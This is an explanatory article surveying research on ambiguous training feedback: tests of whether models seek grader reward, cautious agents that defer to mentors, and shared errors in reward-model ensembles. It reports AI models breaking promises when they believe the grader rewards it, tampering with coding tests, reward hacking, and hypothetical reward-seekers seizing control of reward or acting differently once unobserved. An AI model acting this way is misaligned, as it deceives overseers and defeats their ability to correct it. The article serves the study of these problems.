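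The obvious experiment is to teach a model that the grader prefers a certain coding style, then see whether the model adopts it. Højmark and colleagues used harmless choices, such as building a list with an explicit loop or with a compact expression called a comprehension. A model that switched to comprehensions might be trying to please the grader, but it might instead want only to serve its users and assume that they like what the grader likes.

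Researchers trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then fine-tuned it on documents in which EU law favored comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership must support EU law, and it started writing comprehensions. The experiment gave about the same result whichever authority the documents described, so it couldn't show which one the model was trying to please. The researchers call this problem belief transfer.

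The solution was to give the grader and another authority opposite preferences.

| What the documents imply | A model that follows the grader | A model that follows users |
|---|---|---|
| Grader prefers comprehensions | Comprehensions | Probably comprehensions |
| Grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops | Comprehensions | Loops |
| Grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions | Loops | Comprehensions |

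Højmark and colleagues fine-tune one copy of the model on each of the last two sets of documents and calculate

R(grader prefers f, users prefer the opposite) − R(grader prefers the opposite, users prefer f)

where f is a style, such as comprehensions, and R is how often the model uses it. A model that always followed the grader would score 1, and one that always followed users would score −1. A model that wrote comprehensions out of habit would use them equally often in both cases and score 0. For most of their results, they convert the rates to log-odds before subtracting, because a style that already appears in 98% of programs has little room to become more common.

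Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short programming tasks, the test identified the right authority every time. The grader-pleasing model, for example, scored 0.81 against users. But on three other sets of tasks, the user-pleasing model leaned slightly toward the grader. Højmark and colleagues think its training to please users hadn't fully worked. That is plausible, but an overseer testing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know whether the model or the test was at fault.

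### What the training checkpoints showed

Højmark and colleagues then applied the test to four checkpoints, or saved copies, from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against each of the other authorities, though the increase was clear on some sets and small or uncertain on others. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two authorities other than the grader, which makes it less likely that later checkpoints were simply more responsive to documents of any kind.

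They also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing its task. When the documents implied that the grader rewarded completing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, the late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time. With the preferences reversed, it broke the promise 9% of the time. For an early checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%.

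The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted, but an overseer who saw only the 9% might have concluded that it was fairly honest. People who hold the view worry about such cases, but an experiment revealed this one, which qualifies their argument. Ordinary behavior under feedback may not show which of two motives a model has, but its behavior after a well-chosen change to its beliefs sometimes can. Overseers can make this change during training, before they release anything.

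The test also identified models that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tasks. The gap in favor of the grader, averaged over the three other authorities, was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and 86 points for a version that had learned to tamper with the coding tests. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the gap rose from 2 points to 15.

vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable answers. The effect did not appear. Perhaps Olmo's training didn't make it seek reward, but a negative result is difficult to interpret. Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to get their documents and training settings to work, and they warn that a null result on a new model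 could mean only that the setup was poor. A positive result is therefore more informative than a negative one.

Like the Bayesian calculation, the test is also limited to the rival goals that somebody has proposed. It compares the grader with users, leadership and EU law, so it can't rule out some other influence that matters more than any of them. It also can't distinguish a model that seeks reward for its own sake from one that seeks reward to avoid modification and protect another goal. Both respond to the grader while it is evaluating them, but they could act very differently once it no longer has power over them.

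Researchers can also look inside the model. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, Anthropic found that suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behavior and lowered its training reward. This is stronger evidence than detection alone because it shows that the representation affected the model's behavior.

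### Whether more varied training removes the ambiguity

The usual remedy for an ambiguous goal is to train in more varied situations, as Langosco and colleagues did by moving the coin. Højmark and colleagues argue that this may fail against reward-seeking. A model that correctly predicts what the grader wants will go for the coin wherever it is. As long as the grader is right, seeking reward and pursuing the intended goal earn the same score, so adding levels won't distinguish them. When the grader makes a mistake, the two behave differently, and the feedback favors the reward-seeker.

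*Physics of RL* proposes, based on a toy model of reinforcement learning, that more varied training could even make reward-seeking more likely. In that model, reward-seeking could start out very rare and still dominate by the end if training was diverse enough.

This might happen, for example, if a developer spreads the same amount of training over 100 kinds of task instead of one. A trick that works on only one kind would then earn a reward a hundredth as often, while working out what the grader wants would help on all of them.

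But doing what the developer intends is also useful on all of them. Variety should therefore help eliminate narrow goals such as "go right" without determining which of these two general goals the model learns. That would depend on how often the grader makes mistakes that a model can exploit, and on how common each way of thinking was at the start.

So far, researchers have mostly argued about such pressures qualitatively. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements could help test claims like the one about variety.

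*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies the importance of the starting point with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how selection changes the average level of a trait. For a model choosing among a fixed set of outputs, the equation reduces to

new rate of the trait − old rate = Cov(w, s)

Here, s is 1 if an output shows the trait and 0 if it doesn't, w is the factor by which the update changes that output's probability, and Cov is the covariance of s and w under the probabilities before the update. If 10% of outputs mention the grader and an update makes each of them 1.5 times as likely, the covariance is 0.05 and the rate rises to 15%.

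If outputs with and without the trait earn the same rewards, and the update depends only on reward, the covariance is zero and the feedback does not change the mixture of motives. The covariance is also zero if no output shows the trait, even if the trait would have earned a high reward. In the paper's simulations, a trait that was absent at the start could neither increase nor decrease. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* similarly finds that the solution a model learns can depend on which strategies it tries early on.

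Real language models are harder to analyze, because an update based on one output also changes the probability of others. Even so, these results give overseers a reason to examine a model before reinforcement learning begins. They may have to read a very large number of outputs. If one output in 10,000 involves reasoning about the grader, an overseer who reads 1,000 outputs has about a 90% chance of seeing no such reasoning. If each stage of training then doubled the odds of such reasoning, it would appear in most outputs after fourteen stages.

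## The view that the learner should assume its feedback is insufficient

Every approach discussed so far requires somebody to find a gap in the feedback before the model acts on it. Some researchers would rather build learners that assume their feedback has gaps. Such a learner keeps track of all the goals or policies that its feedback leaves plausible. It acts alone when they agree on what to do and defers to a person when they don't. The overseer no longer has to certify that the feedback is complete, but must be available and able to answer when the learner defers.

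In CoinRun, this learner would play the ordinary levels by itself, because "get the coin" and "go right" call for the same behavior there. It would stop the first time it saw a coin in the middle of a level, even if nobody had anticipated that the coin could be there. Robots that test their own demonstrations or ask about neglected features do something similar while a person is teaching them, but the learners in this view have no separate teaching phase and can ask at any time.

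### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealized "pessimistic" agent. It starts with a large collection of world-models, each of which predicts what the agent will observe and what reward it will receive, and it updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. It then takes the most probable world-models until they cover a fraction β of the total probability, and chooses the policy with the best worst case among them:

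argmax over π of min over ν in M of V(π, ν)

where M is that set of world-models and V(π, ν) is the expected reward of policy π if world-model ν is true.

Suppose one world-model rewards touching the coin and another rewards touching the right-hand end, each has a probability of 50%, and touching either one ends the level. An agent with β = 0.95 must consider both world-models. When the coin is in the middle, the agent can take it or run past it, but each choice earns nothing under one of the world-models. Every option therefore has a worst case of zero, so the agent hands the decision to a mentor, either a person or a trusted policy. The agent also sometimes defers when its model of the mentor suggests the mentor would earn more.

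Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as its mentor, while the probability of deferring falls toward zero. Their safety result concerns events that have never happened, such as a particular catastrophe. For any such event that a program can recognize within set limits of time and memory, the collection includes a world-model that is identical to the true one until the event happens, after which every reward is zero. No past observation can be evidence against this world-model. As long as it stays in M, causing the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent avoids causing it or defers to the mentor.

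The probability that the agent ever causes the event before the mentor does is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the initial probability of that world-model. If w is one in a million, keeping this bound below 1% requires a β above 0.99999999. But the mentor only has to be someone who wouldn't cause the catastrophe. Nobody has to describe it, and the mentor doesn't have to recognize it in advance.

The same reasoning might restrain an agent that seeks reward for its own sake. One world-model could tie reward to the number that operators type on a keyboard, and another to how satisfied they are. An ordinary Bayesian agent would benefit from seizing the keyboard to find out which model is right. A pessimistic agent would judge that plan by the worse case, in which reward depends on satisfaction, and so give it a low value. Cohen and Hutter offer this only as an informal argument.

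*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) proposes a simpler design. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent assigns some probability to a reward of −L. After a long run of high rewards, it has little to gain from anything new and a lot to lose. It yields to a mentor whenever its expected value falls to −1 or below. If it assigns probability p to receiving −L from now on, that value is at most 1 − (L + 1)p, so with L = 999 a probability of 0.2% is enough to make it yield.

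Ebtekar and Cohen also prove that the number of steps, out of T, on which the agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor grows at most roughly as T^(2/3). But the agent can't distinguish harmful new actions from harmless ones, so it avoids both, including any that would achieve what its mentors never could. It might also build a successor without the same constraints, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

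### An imitator that asks when its models of a person differ

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, apply the same caution to imitation. Their imitator doesn't infer a goal. It keeps a collection of policies that the demonstrator might be following and gives each one a weight, which is its probability given the demonstrator's choices so far. It ranks the policies by weight and takes the nth one seriously if

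wₙ ≥ α(w₁ + … + wₙ)

where α is a threshold that the developers choose. The imitator then gives each action the lowest probability that any of these policies gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator uses the remaining probability to ask the demonstrator.

Suppose the imitator books flights for Alice and has two models of her. A thrifty Alice would book the cheap flight 90% of the time and the non-stop flight 10%. A hurried Alice would book the cheap flight 20% of the time and the non-stop flight 80%. With α = 0.1, the imitator behaves as follows.

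| Weight of "thrifty" | Weight of "hurried" | Books cheap flight | Books non-stop flight | Asks Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |

In the first row, "hurried" passes because its weight of 0.4 is above the threshold of 0.1, a tenth of the total weight. In the second, its weight is only 0.05, so the imitator drops it and stops asking. This is dangerous if Alice is hurried, because the imitator now books the cheap flight 90% of the time when she would have chosen it only 20% of the time. It updates the weights only when Alice makes the choice herself, so it will never get the evidence that could bring "hurried" back. With more policies in the collection, disagreements among the others might still prompt questions.

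The imitator can drop the right policy after only two unlikely answers. If Alice is hurried but chooses the cheap flight both times, which would happen 4% of the time, the weight of "hurried" falls from 0.4 to 0.13 and then to 0.03. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the true policy stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its initial weight. For a hurried Alice, this lower bound is only 75%. Lowering α to 0.001 would raise it to 99.75%, but the imitator would keep more policies and ask more questions. They advise setting α a few orders of magnitude below w, but developers can only estimate w.

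As long as the true policy is in the set, the imitator never takes an action by itself with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. This partly answers the worry that good behavior can't show which goal a model has learned. A policy that copies the demonstrator perfectly until some later date and then does harm would keep its weight throughout training. But it could only make the imitator ask the demonstrator, not do the harm, because the true policy's probability of an action limits the imitator's. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post announcing the algorithm, presents it as a way to bound what such hidden optimizers could accomplish.

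The imitator's questions also become rarer. If θₜ is the probability of asking at step t and |A| is the number of possible actions, then

E[Σₜ θₜ³] ≤ |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12)

Because the expected sum of the cubes is finite, the probability of asking must shrink toward zero, though the number of questions can still be infinite. If θₜ were 1/√t, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, but the imitator would ask about 2,000 questions in the first million steps and never stop asking. The bound can also be very loose. For a hurried Alice it is 144,000, which would allow a question on each of her first 144,000 flights.

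The proof assumes that the collection is countable and includes the demonstrator's exact policy, and that the demonstrator answers whenever the imitator asks. It doesn't require the environment to reset or the demonstrator to always make the same choice in the same situation. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda acknowledge that in practice the collection will often not include the exact policy.

In a toy test, their imitator recommended restaurants to three clients, who would leave if the recommendations clearly didn't match their tastes. It had about half a million candidate policies. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked about 487 questions per run, and no client left. On most steps nobody wanted a restaurant, so these questions covered roughly 4% of the recommendations.

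### Why ordinary imitation is a weaker safeguard

Developers of language models already use imitation as a safeguard. During reinforcement learning, they usually penalize the model for moving away from a base model trained to predict human text. They measure the distance by KL divergence, which is roughly how much evidence the new model's outputs give that the base model didn't produce them. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that this safeguard is weakest in new situations, where it matters most.

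An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages its candidate policies instead of taking the minimum. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it would book Alice's cheap flight 62% of the time without asking. In a new situation, it must also give some probability to actions that the demonstrator would never take, because it has no evidence to rule them out. If it gives such an action a probability of one in a thousand, an agent that takes the action equally often has a KL divergence of zero from the imitator but an infinite one from the demonstrator.

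An agent trained for reward can seek out these actions. For every policy the imitator gives weight to, there is another that behaves identically until some unprecedented event and then pursues reward. If a program needs k extra bits to describe the switch, this second policy starts with at least 2⁻ᵏ of the original's weight, and data from before the event can't change that ratio. The agent can therefore switch to nearly optimal reward-seeking for a total penalty of about k bits. More human data increases this penalty only indirectly, by making simple unprecedented events harder to find, and this provably happens extremely slowly.

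They looked for a similar effect in Mixtral, an open language model. They trained it to play a teacher, rewarded it for how positive the student's replies sounded, and limited its total KL divergence from the base model in each conversation. With a limit of 20 nats (a unit of information), the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the scoring model rated this silence as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The first few silences used up much of the allowed divergence, but continuing to stay silent added little more. An AI judge preferred the base model's conversations 89% of the time with this limit, and 85% of the time with a limit of 10 nats. This supports the claim that reinforcement learning amplifies simple behavior that people rarely show, but it doesn't test the predicted switch to reward-seeking after an unprecedented event.

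As a remedy, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues propose using the conservative imitator as the base model. It gives no action more probability than the demonstrator does, so an agent that stays close to it stays at least as close to the demonstrator. The problem they describe comes from optimizing against an imitator. Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025) that imitation alone probably doesn't pose a risk of human extinction.

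### An agent that asked too late

Nobody knows how to run the conservative imitator on a large neural network, because it would have to track the probabilities of a vast number of policies. Practical systems use a measure of uncertainty that takes less computation. *When to ASK* (2026), for example, randomly switches off parts of an agent's network, measures how much the agent's choices vary, and consults a language model when the variation is high.

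Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested easily computed signals for when an agent should ask for help in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They trained an agent on ordinary CoinRun levels, moved the coin, and let the agent ask an expert that had trained with moved coins. In one set of tests, the agent asked when it was unsure which action to take. It collected more coins than an agent that never asked, but it mostly asked after reaching the right-hand wall and rarely when it met the coin. Asking at random moments worked significantly better because some of the questions came early enough to help.

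The agent's uncertainty was about how to act, so it could be confident about how to run right without any information about whether running right was the goal. The researchers then tried a detector of unusual observations, but even its better version, which used the agent's internal representation of the screen, did only about as well as asking at random.

To see how well a system could decide when to ask, the researchers trained two systems on the moved-coin levels. Both did far better than random asking. The one given the screen asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one given only the agent's internal representation asked less often when the coin was present (6.1%) than when it was absent (13.4%), and tended to ask near ledges. The researchers concluded that the agent didn't represent the coin at all. Under the theory, the learner asks because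 "get the coin" is still among its hypotheses, but this agent had nothing from which to build that hypothesis.

*Unanimously Wrong* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Kirichenko and colleagues, which found that leading language models almost never declined to answer when they should have, and that training them to reason made this worse.

### Searching for the levels where goals part

A learner that waits for a distinguishing situation may not recognize it. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, instead train an agent against an adversary that looks for such situations. The regret G is the best possible reward on a set of levels minus what the agent earns there. The adversary chooses the mix of levels Λ that makes regret largest, and training looks for the policy π that makes this worst case smallest:

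min over π of max over Λ of G(π, Λ)

In one of the mazes, a mouse earns a reward for reaching cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner. A mouse that always runs to the corner has zero regret when the cheese is there. The adversary therefore offers more levels with the cheese elsewhere, without anyone having to specify "go to the corner" as the rival goal.

Ordinary training tries to maximize average reward but in practice stops somewhat short of the maximum. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and training stops within 0.01 of the best average, an agent with the wrong goal can pass if at most 1% of levels distinguish that goal from the intended one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent within 0.01 of the best worst-case regret loses at most 0.01 on any mix of the available levels, no matter how rare the distinguishing levels were in training.

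They compared the two approaches in three mazes and varied the share of distinguishing levels. In the corner maze, and in another where the mouse collects keys to open chests, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until the share reached around 10%. In a third maze, where the cheese usually sits on a dish, about 1% was enough. All the regret-based methods learned the right goal in the corner maze at 1%. The strongest method, which could edit levels and knew the best possible score on each, learned the right goal in all three mazes when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

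Outside such experiments, the best possible score is usually unknown. In the maze with keys, the level-editing method did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate that score from the agent's past scores, because the agent rarely scored high by chance on the distinguishing levels. If training began with no distinguishing levels, the method could succeed only if its edits could create them.

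Minimax-regret training also needs correct rewards in the levels that the adversary finds. A game provides these automatically. If the rewards came from a reward model trained only on levels with the cheese in the corner, the feedback would not determine its scores for other levels, yet the adversary would calculate regret from those scores. This training therefore helps when correct feedback exists but rarely covers the situations that matter, but somebody still has to supply any feedback that is missing.

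### What it costs to keep asking

A cautious learner may need to ask very often. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that in general any algorithm either asks its mentor constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, because past answers are no guide if every new situation could call for a different one. The paper also proves that the rate of questions can fall toward zero when the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an algorithm could learn if mistakes were harmless. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this kind of result to agents whose actions can permanently change their environment, provided they can apply what they learn in one state to similar ones.

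Some questions aren't worth asking. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate computers and robots, notes that asking whenever confidence drops defeats the purpose of autonomy, and that a slightly uncertain action may be worth trying if the agent can undo it. The conservative imitator doesn't consider whether a question is worth asking. It asks when its policies give different probabilities, even if Alice would hardly care which flight it booked. The pessimistic agent does compare the value of its options, but only in the worst case.

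The most serious problem arises when the overseer doesn't know the answer. An engineer who misses a subtle flaw will approve faulty code, and the learner will treat the approval as correct. The conservative imitator's guarantees are relative to the demonstrator, so they hold even if the imitator learns to repeat the demonstrator's mistakes. Golden Handcuffs requires less of its mentors, who need to know a safe action but don't have to recognize every dangerous one. For example, an engineer who can't judge the code could still refuse to release it.

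*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) shows that an agent without a mentor can learn while avoiding irreparable errors if it declines to act in unfamiliar situations. But if every situation is far from anything familiar, the agent has no safe way to find out where acting would help.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) uses several models to decide when to abstain. The method draws an output from one of them at random and is less likely to accept it if some of the models give it a low probability. If developers assume that at least one of the two models of Alice is safe and allow a single attempt, the method books the cheap flight with probability 0.2 and the non-stop flight with probability 0.1, and abstains with probability 0.7, as the conservative imitator does when it asks. A second attempt cuts the chance of abstaining to 0.49 but raises the chance of a non-stop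 booking to 0.17, more than a thrifty Alice would allow. If both models make the same mistake with the same probability, the method accepts that output whenever it draws it.

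## Whether reward models share the same mistakes

Query by committee, the conservative imitator and consensus sampling all let a system proceed without consulting a person when its models agree. How safe that is depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. Suppose each of five reward models prefers the worse of two answers 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all five will be wrong about once in 3,000 comparisons, and an overseer loses little by not checking the cases where they agree. If they always make the same mistakes, all five will be wrong once in five comparisons and they will never disagree.

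A shared error is a mistake that every member makes. The CoinRun agents were an extreme case of this. Reward models for language vary more than those agents did, and researchers have spent several years measuring how much more.

### Choosing labels by disagreement

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested whether developers could use disagreement within an ensemble of reward models to choose which preference labels to collect. They used a dataset in which people had compared pairs of machine-written summaries, mostly of Reddit posts. Each reward model started as a copy of the same pretrained language model, which had 417 million parameters. They gave each copy a new final layer with random starting values, then fine-tuned the whole copy on its own random half of the comparisons.

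At each step, they drew 16 comparisons and revealed the human label for the one on which the ensemble members' predictions varied most. After 4,096 labels, the resulting reward model was not significantly more accurate than one trained on labels for randomly chosen comparisons.

Perhaps the comparisons were all about equally informative, in which case no method could have beaten random choice. To examine the uncertainty estimates directly, Gleave and Irving trained one reward model on the full dataset and treated its predictions as the truth. They then trained ensembles on labels sampled from those predictions, so they could calculate exactly how wrong each ensemble was about each pair. The variance between an ensemble's members had a rank correlation with its error of 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42, which was the best result they found. At 0.36, the variance explained only about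 13% of the variation in error.

The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, so its confidence roughly matched how often it agreed with the human label. But much of the uncertainty was aleatoric, because people often disagree about summaries. The differences between members were supposed to isolate the epistemic uncertainty, but did so poorly.

Gleave and Irving suspected that their reward models made similar mistakes because they were all fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. Fine-tuning changes a pretrained model only slightly, so it needs few labels but also leaves the copies alike. This remained a conjecture because they studied a single task and did not compare their ensembles with ones built from several pretrained models.

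### Ensembles as a defense against reward hacking

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, had more success with a different use of ensembles. In overoptimization, a language model keeps raising its score from a reward model while the real quality of its answers starts to fall. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models that differed only in their random seeds, and combined their scores in three ways: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement,

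mean(R) − λ · Var(R)

where λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose four members give a bad answer 8 and the fifth gives it 2. The average is 6.8, the lowest score is 2, and the penalized score with λ = 0.5 is 3.9. One dissenting member is enough to make the answer much less attractive under the last two rules. If the fifth member also gives it 8, all three rules return 8.

When Coste and colleagues picked the best of up to 12,500 answers by the lowest score or the penalized score, they saw no overoptimization, even after deliberately mislabeling a quarter of the training comparisons. Picking by the plain average did lead to overoptimization with the mislabeled data. In reinforcement learning, both conservative rules reduced overoptimization, and a small KL penalty eliminated what remained. With a single reward model, the KL penalty had to be 20 times as large, which made the final answers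 worse.

In these experiments, a larger "gold" reward model stood in for people, both supplying the preference labels and judging the results. The five ensemble members made different chance errors in imitating it, and the conservative rules suppressed those errors. But where the gold model's scores differed from what people want, the scores still counted as correct. Coste and colleagues therefore showed that ensembles can remove errors that differ between members, but their results provide little evidence about errors that a whole family of reward models shares.

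In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human preference labels for two of their three tasks, and also tested the effect of pretraining. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models from scratch with different seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times. This gave 25 reward models per task and size, all with nearly the same accuracy on held-out data. When they used each reward model to pick the best of 16 answers, two models from different pretraining runs picked different answers more than half the time. Reward models from the same run tended to overrate the answers the others picked.

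Ensembles drawn from different pretraining runs also worked better. On one summarization task, summaries picked by a single large reward model beat the starting model's 85.3% of the time, according to a still larger reward model. The rate was 87.3% for an ensemble from one pretraining run and 90% for an ensemble from five. This supports Gleave and Irving's conjecture that shared pretraining limits an ensemble, although Eisenstein and colleagues measured the quality of the chosen summaries, not how well disagreement predicts error.

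### The answers that turned into lists

Even the differently pretrained reward models shared errors that a language model could exploit. In the preference data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After reinforcement learning against the average of five differently pretrained reward models, about half of the assistant's answers were lists. Training against each of three of these models on its own had the same effect.

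By that count, there was no reason in the labels to favor lists, yet reward models with separate pretraining learned to reward them. The feedback didn't specify whether a list made a response better, and the models resolved that ambiguity in the same way.

Eisenstein and colleagues explain why the ensemble gave no warning. Members of an ensemble tend to differ over borderline cases, where a slight change in a reward model can reverse its preference. They differ much less about answers far from the training data, even when they are all wrong. Reinforcement learning moved the assistant toward such answers, and every member extrapolated in the same direction, so a penalty for disagreement couldn't help.

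Other shared errors began as weak patterns in the feedback. People had preferred slightly longer summaries that copied slightly more of the original post, and training against the ensemble roughly doubled both the length and the amount of copying. In a third task, which rewarded factual consistency, summaries became shorter and included fewer numbers. These changes make false statements less likely but also make the summaries less useful.

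Eisenstein and colleagues first evaluated the results with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data. They found more reward hacking when they switched to PaLM 2, a general language model that had not seen those data. An evaluator trained on the same labels can make the same mistakes, which is a further reason to be cautious about the clean results that Coste and colleagues obtained with their gold model.

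### What averaging removes and what disagreement measures

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain these results mathematically. They use "judge" for any model that scores answers, whether it is a reward model or a language model asked for a verdict. In the simplest version of their analysis, judge j gives answer a the score

rⱼ(a) = q(a) + c(a) + uⱼ(a)

where q is the answer's true quality, c is the error that all the judges share, and uⱼ is the judge's own error. The errors average zero over the possible answers to a prompt and are independent of each other, and every uⱼ has the same variance.

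The average score of J judges is q + c + ū, where ū is the average of their own errors. Those errors partly cancel, but c is the same in every score, so averaging leaves all of it:

Var(error of the average) = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

To measure disagreement, subtract the average from each judge's score. Both q and c drop out, leaving uⱼ − ū. The expected disagreement D, the mean squared distance from the average, is therefore

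E[D] = ((J − 1)/J) · Var(u)

Disagreement measures only the kind of error that averaging reduces. It contains no information about c.

The correlation between two judges' errors, ρ, is the shared part of the variance divided by the total, Var(c)/(Var(c) + Var(u)). Substituting this into the first formula gives the number of fully independent judges whose average would be equally accurate:

J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

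With five judges and a correlation of 0.6, this is 5/3.4, or about 1.47. With ten judges, it is 10/6.4, or about 1.56. The figure can't exceed 1/0.6, or about 1.67, however many judges the overseer adds. In the table, each judge's errors have a total variance of 1.

| Judges | Error correlation | Variance left in the average | Expected disagreement | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
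| 5 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 1.47 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 1.56 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.66 |

The overseer can observe how much the judges disagree but not the error variance of their average, and the same disagreement can occur with different error variances. Five judges with independent errors, each with variance 0.4, would have the same expected disagreement as in the second row, 0.32, but their average would have an error variance of 0.08 rather than 0.68.

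Shared error matters more when a system searches for high scores, because the search tends to select answers with large positive errors. Suppose a system generates K answers and keeps the one with the highest average score across judges. If the errors in these averages are normally distributed with variance v, Afrin and Shihab prove that the winning score overstates the answer's quality by at most √(2v log K) on average. For K = 32, the bound is 1.18 with five independent judges and 2.17 with five whose errors have a correlation of 0.6. Doubling the correlated panel to ten judges lowers the bound only to 2.11. The actual overstatement may be much smaller than these bounds.

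### Why scores alone cannot reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab prove in a few lines that neither disagreement nor any more sophisticated statistic can detect the shared error without outside information or further assumptions.

Write each score as true quality plus total error, q(a) + eⱼ(a). Now choose any function h(a) that averages zero over the possible answers. Add h to the quality and subtract it from every judge's error. The scores don't change:

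(q + h) + (eⱼ − h) = q + eⱼ

The original account and the altered one therefore imply the same scores for every judge and every answer, so any statistic calculated from the scores is also the same under both. But the shared error differs between the two accounts by h, which could be almost anything, so the scores can't determine the shared error.

Suppose, for example, that three judges score a plain answer and a list. The table gives two explanations of their scores.

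| Answer | Scores | Quality and errors if the judges are right on average | Quality and errors if they all overrate lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4, 5, 6 | 5, with errors −1, 0, 1 | 8, with errors −4, −3, −2 |
| List | 7, 8, 9 | 8, with errors −1, 0, 1 | 5, with errors 2, 3, 4 |

Here h is 3 for the plain answer and −3 for the list. The ensemble picks the list, which is right under the first explanation and wrong under the second. A fourth judge who scored the answers 5 and 8 would also fit both explanations.

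The argument resembles the earlier proofs that different reward functions can produce identical feedback, except that the ambiguity is now in the judges' scores. An added assumption could remove this ambiguity. For example, if the overseer knew that format has no effect on quality, it could identify a consistent preference for lists over otherwise identical answers as an error. But it would have to learn this about format from something other than the scores.

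### Two measurements from outside the ensemble

Afrin and Shihab propose comparing the ensemble with an anchor, a separate measurement of quality such as a program that checks the answer to a math problem. A perfect anchor would reveal the ensemble's error directly. But most anchors have errors of their own, which are easy to mistake for a shared error in the ensemble.

Let ē be the error of the ensemble's average and η the anchor's error. Subtracting the anchor's measurement from the ensemble's score leaves ē − η. If the two errors are independent, its variance is Var(ē) + Var(η). With the five correlated judges and an anchor whose error variance is 0.5, the overseer would calculate an error variance of 1.18 for the ensemble when the true value is 0.68. The anchor's error would look like an error shared by all the judges, because it was subtracted from each of their scores.

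A second anchor solves this problem. Instead of squaring one difference, the overseer multiplies the differences from the two anchors and averages the result over many answers:

E[(ē − η₁)(ē − η₂)] = Var(ē)

Multiplying out the left side gives ē² plus the terms −ēη₁, −ēη₂ and η₁η₂. Those last three average to zero if the ensemble's error and the two anchors' errors are all uncorrelated with one another. In a simulation where the true variance was 0.625, one anchor with an error variance of 1 gave an estimate of 1.626, while two such anchors gave 0.623.

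The remedy can fail badly if the anchors share the ensemble's mistakes. If both anchors overrate lists exactly as much as the five judges do, the shared error cancels in both differences, and the overseer would calculate 0.08 instead of 0.68. Anchors that share a mistake only with each other would make the ensemble look worse than it is, which is a safer failure. Afrin and Shihab recommend anchors that work in different ways, such as an exact checker and a separate AI judge. Two closely related language models would be a poor choice, and a second group of people with the same habits as the original labelers might be too.

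### What the audits of real reward models found

Afrin and Shihab also audited real reward models and found that a panel of four, from three model families, was equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges. This figure is rough because they measured it against a single held-out reward model. That model's own errors would make the panel members look more correlated than they were, while any errors it shared with the panel would make them look less correlated.

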